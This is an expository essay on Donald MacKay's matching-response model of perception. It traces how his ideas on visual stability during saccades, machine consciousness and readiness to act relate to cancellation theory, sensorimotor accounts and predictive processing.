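MacKay distinguished the rules that govern how a system works from those that govern how somebody builds it. Genes guide the construction of a human brain, and the result is a conscious person, so building a system by rule need not prevent it from being conscious. He saw the problem in systems that function wholly by rule, and he looked to physical experiment for a way to avoid it.

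It is hard to see how replacing computed random numbers with electrical noise could make a machine conscious. A chatbot that picks its words with computed random numbers follows rules throughout. If it took those numbers from electrical noise instead, it would perform a physical experiment at every word, but its conversation would be no different, and few people would think it had become conscious. MacKay never said that noise was sufficient. He saw no technical reason to assert or deny that an artificial system could be the brain of a conscious person, and he called the question open. He suggested that consciousness may require self-evaluation, which gives investigators something besides noise to look for inside a machine. But a necessary condition may not be sufficient, so finding self-evaluation would not prove that the machine was conscious.

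## The model in perception research, from 1958 to the present

People look around in quick eye movements called saccades, with pauses in between. A 40-degree saccade takes about a tenth of a second, according to *A Comparison of the Effects of Active and Passive Image-Displacements* (Judge, 1976), a thesis from MacKay's department at Keele. The image of a room therefore sweeps across the retina at about 400 degrees a second, but the room seems to stay still. When something outside the viewer moves the whole scene in a similar way, the motion is highly visible and somewhat disturbing, according to *Interaction between Eye Movements and Vision Perception during Saccades* (2014).

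MacKay used this puzzle to test his model. If perceiving is a matching response, the model has to explain why the perceived world stays the same when the incoming signals change so much.

### Subtracting the shift or expecting it

The German biologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed the best-known answer in 1950. In their account, the brain keeps a copy of each command it sends to the eye muscles and uses the copy to predict how the image will shift. It then subtracts the prediction from the actual shift and attributes any difference to movement in the world.

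Suppose the eye turns right by e degrees while the world moves right by d. Relative to the eye, the image shifts by r = d − e. If the brain estimates the eye's turn as ê, it calculates the world's movement as

d̂ = r + ê = d + (ê − e)

If the world is still and the estimate is correct, the answer is zero. But if the estimate is 10% too low for a 10-degree saccade, the answer is −1 degree, and the room should seem to jump left by twice the width of the full moon.

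MacKay thought the brain had no need to cancel the image motion that eye movements cause. When someone slides a hand across a table, the grain passes under the fingers but the table seems still, because that is how a stationary table should feel. He treated eye movements the same way, and titled a 1972 paper "Voluntary eye movements as questions". On this view, a person who looks to the right is asking what is there, and the change in the image is the answer. The agent's conditional readiness is already set for a still room, and the agent revises it only if a still room could not have produced that answer.

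In the same symbols, which are not MacKay's, the agent revises its readiness if

|r + ê| > T

where T is a threshold of evidence. If T is 2 degrees, an error of 1 degree in the estimate does no harm.

This fits the wider account of space in MacKay's "Theoretical Models of Space Perception", first given as a talk in Cambridge in 1955 and published in revised form in 1962. There he described percepts as regularities that last or recur long enough for the organising system to reflect them. A room is such a regularity. A lamp to the left of the viewer's chair is still there after a saccade, so the viewer's readiness to reach for it needs no change.

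### What both answers explain

In a handbook chapter of 1973, MacKay set out the main facts that a theory of visual stability has to explain.

| What happens | Command to the eye muscles | Image on the retina | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person looks around normally | Yes | Shifts | A still world |
| A finger taps the eyelid | No | Shifts | A moving world |
| The person tries to turn a paralysed eye | Yes | Stays put | A moving world |
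| An optical device makes the image follow the eye | Yes | Stays put | A moving world |

The second row also counts against a third theory, that stretch receptors in the eye muscles signal to the brain where the eye is pointing. According to Scientific American, pushing the eyeball activates those receptors too, although not in a coordinated way, and the world still seems to move. The person moves the finger voluntarily, so intending the push is not enough to keep the world looking still.

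MacKay added an example that readers can try by walking towards a nearby object while looking at it through powerful binoculars. Suppose the binoculars magnify tenfold and the object is 20 metres away, so that it looks 2 metres away. A half-metre step towards something 2 metres away should enlarge its image by a third, but the image actually grows by under 3%. Because the expected change doesn't happen, the object seems to move.

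Cancellation and MacKay's account both explain all these cases, because in both the brain compares the image with what the command leads it to expect. Some psychologists grouped MacKay with von Holst as a cancellation theorist. In 1974 MacKay and Mittelstaedt published a paper on visual stability subtitled "reafference revisited", after von Holst and Mittelstaedt's word for sensory signals that an animal's own movement causes. An experimenter who wants to separate the two accounts has to test what happens when the prediction is slightly wrong, or when parts of the image behave differently.

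### Flashes and moving images

MacKay tried the second approach in an experiment he reported in *Nature* in 1958. A stroboscope lit the room in flashes, while some objects in it glowed steadily. When the observer pressed repeatedly on the eyeball, the glowing objects and the flash-lit surroundings seemed to move relative to each other.

When the eye moves, steadily glowing objects draw continuous streaks across the retina, while surroundings lit by flashes leave a series of separate images. If each push on the eye lasted exactly as long as the gap between flashes, the surroundings would fall on the same part of the retina every time, and only the glowing objects would leave a streak.

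The result counts against any theory on which a single estimate of the eye's position determines where everything appears, since the push displaced both images equally. A defender of cancellation could reply that pressing the eye involves no command to the eye muscles, so there was no prediction to subtract. They could also reply that the split may arise at an earlier stage, in cells that respond more strongly to streaks than to separate images. The experiment showed that the kind of image motion matters, but not that the brain does without subtraction.

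MacKay next challenged the belief that the brain reduces vision during a saccade. The psychologist Edwin Holt had proposed this "central anaesthesia" in 1903, after finding that a lighted opening often vanished when the eye swept past it. Holt thought a swinging pendulum gave the resting eye the same stimulus as the moving eye received. But as Judge explains, the pendulum moved at 80 degrees a second and the eye at about 400, so blur alone could account for the difference.

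Frances Volkmann obtained better evidence in 1962 with flashes of 20 microseconds, too short to blur. During a saccade, a flash had to be about three times as bright as usual for people to see it. In 1968 Volkmann and colleagues found that the effect began up to 50 milliseconds before the eye moved. Since the image had not yet shifted, many researchers concluded that the command to move the eye was reducing sensitivity.

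MacKay (1970), in *Elevation of Visual Threshold by Displacement of Retinal Image*, kept the observer's eye still and moved the image in the outer part of the visual field. The threshold for seeing a test flash rose, even when the flash preceded the movement by up to 40 milliseconds. An event can therefore interfere with the perception of an earlier one, presumably because the brain has not finished processing the first. So the early onset that Volkmann found does not prove that a command was at work.

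Judge then measured how much of the effect image motion could explain. A saccade of 6 degrees raised the threshold by 0.5 log units (a factor of 3.2). Moving the image in nearly the same way past a resting eye raised it by about 0.3 log units (a factor of 2). That leaves at most 0.2 log units (a factor of 1.6) for the saccade itself, and Judge thought the jolt to the retina might account for even this. Only a few people took part, so the exact split is uncertain, but image motion clearly explains a large share of what researchers had attributed to the command. Vision scientists still use the result. *Perceptual saccadic suppression starts in the retina*, published in 2020, cites MacKay's experiment.

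Reduced sensitivity does not by itself explain stability, though, because a person who sees poorly for a moment could still notice afterwards that the room had shifted.

MacKay's other 1970 experiment dealt with where things appear to be. People misplace brief flashes around the time of a saccade. Mateeff (1978), in *Saccadic eye movements and localization of visual stimuli*, used flashes of 0.5 and 9 milliseconds and found that observers saw them shifted in the direction of the saccade, by an amount that depended on the timing. A simple explanation based on cancellation is that the brain's estimate of the eye's position is briefly out of step with the eye, so the brain subtracts the wrong amount.

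MacKay found that people also misplace test flashes when the eye stays still and the image jumps as it would in a saccade. Because there is no command to move the eye in this case, a badly timed copy of that command cannot explain the errors. Van Wetter and Van Opstal (2008), in *Experimental test of visuomotor updating models that explain perisaccadic mislocalization*, likewise attributed the errors to visual perception and not to slow feedback from the eye-movement system. They found that the visual effect stopped growing at about 10 degrees and depended on how long the target lasted. MacKay's result shows that image motion is enough to produce the error, but the command may still contribute during real saccades.

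### How well the brain knows where the eye is

Cancellation depends on a good estimate of the eye's movement, and experiments in the dark show that the brain's estimate can be quite good. Van Wetter and Van Opstal cite Hallett and Lightstone's 1976 finding that when a target flashes in darkness before or during one saccade, the next saccade still reaches it accurately.

Suppose a light flashes 10 degrees to the right, and the eye then moves 6 degrees up before turning to the light. A brain that relied only on where the flash fell on the retina would send the eye 10 degrees right and miss by 6. To hit the target, the brain must also move the eye 6 degrees down, and in the dark it can't get that correction from anything visible.

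A visual nerve cell responds to light from one patch of the scene, its receptive field. Recordings from animals show that, around the time of a saccade, some cells begin to respond to the patch that their field will cover once the eye has landed. *Transient spatiotopic integration across saccadic eye* (2013) describes this remapping as perhaps the most tantalising evidence that active mechanisms keep vision stable. In monkeys, Marc Sommer and Robert Wurtz traced a signal about the coming movement from the midbrain through the thalamus to the frontal cortex. When they silenced the relay in the thalamus, the monkeys made errors in the second of two saccades to remembered targets.

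These findings rule out any theory of visual stability that ignores the command to move the eyes. MacKay's theory includes the command, because an agent has to know what movement it ordered to judge the sensory input that follows. Remapping could prepare the brain either to subtract a shift or to check that the expected things appear in the expected places.

Small displacements separate the two accounts better. If an experimenter moves an object during a saccade, people usually fail to notice unless it moves by at least 10% to 30% of the saccade's size, according to estimates collected in MacAskill (2003). During a 10-degree saccade, a jump of 1 to 3 degrees can go unnoticed, though a person whose eyes are still would notice a much smaller one.

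In the 1990s, Heiner Deubel and colleagues removed the target during the saccade and brought it back a moment after the eye had landed. People then noticed much smaller displacements. The brain must therefore have had the information to detect them, but didn't use it when the target was already in view. This is evidence against an explanation that a cancellation theorist could offer, that the estimate is too rough to reveal such jumps.

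MacKay's account can explain this. If the agent finds something suitable near the expected place, it has no reason to doubt that the room is still. If it finds nothing there, it cannot confirm this and relies on its more exact estimate. A newer theory, in which the brain looks for a reference object near where the eye lands, follows the same logic. But if a cancellation theorist adds a tolerance to the subtraction, the two formulas above give nearly the same predictions. The evidence favours the view that the brain assumes stability and checks it, but does not rule out subtraction. In 2014, *Interaction between Eye Movements and Vision Perception during Saccades* still described the problem as far from solved.

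### The bottle in the hand

This same puzzle led Kevin O'Regan, a psychologist trained in theoretical physics, to doubt established ideas about vision. O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, proposed that seeing is a way of exploring the world, and named MacKay's work as their main source of inspiration. O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005), in *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity in an account of sensory consciousness*, credited MacKay's 1962 paper with the idea of laws of sensorimotor contingency. A sensorimotor contingency is a lawful relation between an agent's movements and the sensory changes they produce.

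They also borrowed an example from MacKay. A blind person holds a bottle without moving. The skin soon adapts, so the hand sends few signals, but the person still feels a whole bottle. MacKay explained that the nervous system is ready for what would happen if the hand moved. If it slid up, it would close around a narrower neck, and if it slid down, it would meet the rough edge of the label. He thought that seeing a bottle works the same way, with eye movements in place of hand movements.

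O'Regan and Noë developed this into an account of how a brain could recognise shapes without knowing how its own signals are arranged. Even if the fibres of the optic nerve were scrambled, the pattern of signals would stay the same as the eye moved along a long straight line, because every receptor on the line's image would stay on it. The pattern would change when the eye moved off the line. This rule holds for straight lines under any wiring, so the brain could use it to identify them, much as a routine of strokes and turns identified a triangle in MacKay's model.

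MacKay's bottle illustrates contingencies that depend on the object. O'Regan and Noë also added a class that depends on the sense organ. For example, a blink blanks out the visual image but doesn't affect hearing, and turning the head changes the delay between sounds at the two ears. They used these differences to explain why seeing doesn't feel like hearing, whereas earlier theories had appealed to special properties of the nerves involved.

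The larger change is in how the agent relates to a representation of the world. MacKay's agent represents the world internally, through its readiness to act. O'Regan and Noë deny that the brain builds a copy of the world whose activation produces experience. They argue that the world serves as an outside memory, which the perceiver consults by looking. They accept that the brain stores what it has learned about contingencies, so their view is closer to MacKay's than it first appears, but they hold that a person sees something only while using that knowledge.

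An obvious difficulty is that machines can master contingencies too. O'Regan and Noë themselves describe a guided missile that is "tuned" to the way its target's image shifts right when the missile turns left. Few people would say that the missile has visual experiences. They reply that awareness also requires using what is perceived in thought, planning or speech. A driver deep in conversation may steer by the car ahead without noticing that it is red, and becomes aware of the colour when using it in one of these ways. This is close to MacKay's division between an organising system and a supervisory level.

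Seeing a bottle feels different from thinking about one, even though people can use both in planning. In 2005, O'Regan and colleagues attributed the difference to two measurable properties. Corporality is how much bodily movements change a signal, and alerting capacity is how strongly a sudden change in the signal attracts attention. A bottle in full view has a high degree of both, while a bottle in another room has neither. The sense of where one's limbs are has corporality but little alerting capacity, which is why, on their account, it hardly feels like a sensation. The two properties plausibly order experiences from more to less sensory, but they don't explain why there is any feeling at all, because an engineer could build a robot that scores highly on both.

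O'Regan and Noë state their debt to MacKay. Resemblance alone would be weak evidence of it, because similar ideas predate his model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* begins its history with George Berkeley in 1709, and O'Regan and Noë quote a 1949 passage by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle about a man who is ready for how a thimble will look if he moves closer. MacKay added a mechanism by which such readiness grows out of success and failure in action.

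### Matching and predicting

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects itself when it is wrong. Its proponents also count MacKay among their forerunners. They place his 1956 chapter on automata in a tradition that goes back to the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who held that perceiving means inferring the causes of sensations.

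The method also has an origin in data compression. Neighbouring points in a picture tend to be about equally bright, so an engineer can save capacity by sending only the differences. Brightness values of 100, 101, 101 and 103 become 100, +1, 0 and +2. Engineers at Bell Labs developed this technique in the 1950s. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard used it in a multi-level computer model of the visual cortex. Each level predicts the activity of the level below, and only the errors travel upwards. After training on thousands of patches from five natural scenes, the first level responded to edges and bars and the second to combinations of them.

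This has much in common with MacKay's model. In both, perceiving is an activity that tries to match the incoming signals, a mismatch leads to revision, and an internal routine can run without any input. But naming MacKay as a forerunner is weaker evidence of his influence than O'Regan and Noë's acknowledgement. The engineering that led to Rao and Ballard's model doesn't depend on him, and he may belong in this history mostly as someone who had a similar idea early.

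The two theories also differ in what counts as a match. In predictive processing, the brain generates the signals it expects, and the match is good when these differ little from the signals it receives. In MacKay's model, the organising system needs a response that copes with the signals but need not resemble them. Someone catching a ball may be ready with the right hand movement without having predicted the pattern on the ball. A person may also predict the ticking of a clock perfectly without preparing any response to it.

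Eye movements show how MacKay's model differs from predictive processing. A system that subtracts predicted signals and passes on the remainder works much like the cancellation that MacKay rejected. He thought the expected change in the image was useful because it confirmed that the room was still there. Predictive processing can accommodate this, since a successful prediction also supports the hypothesis behind it, but the confirmation is then an absence of error.

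Critics of predictive processing often raise the dark room problem. If the brain aims only to reduce prediction error, an agent should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing in it would surprise the agent. Defenders reply that living things also expect to be fed, warm and active, so hunger in a dark room produces a large prediction error. This reply works only if these expectations persist however often events contradict them, and an expectation that persists in this way functions as a goal. MacKay's model keeps goals separate from expectations, so a woman who wants to reach the lamp has a reason to cross the dark room even if she can predict everything in it.
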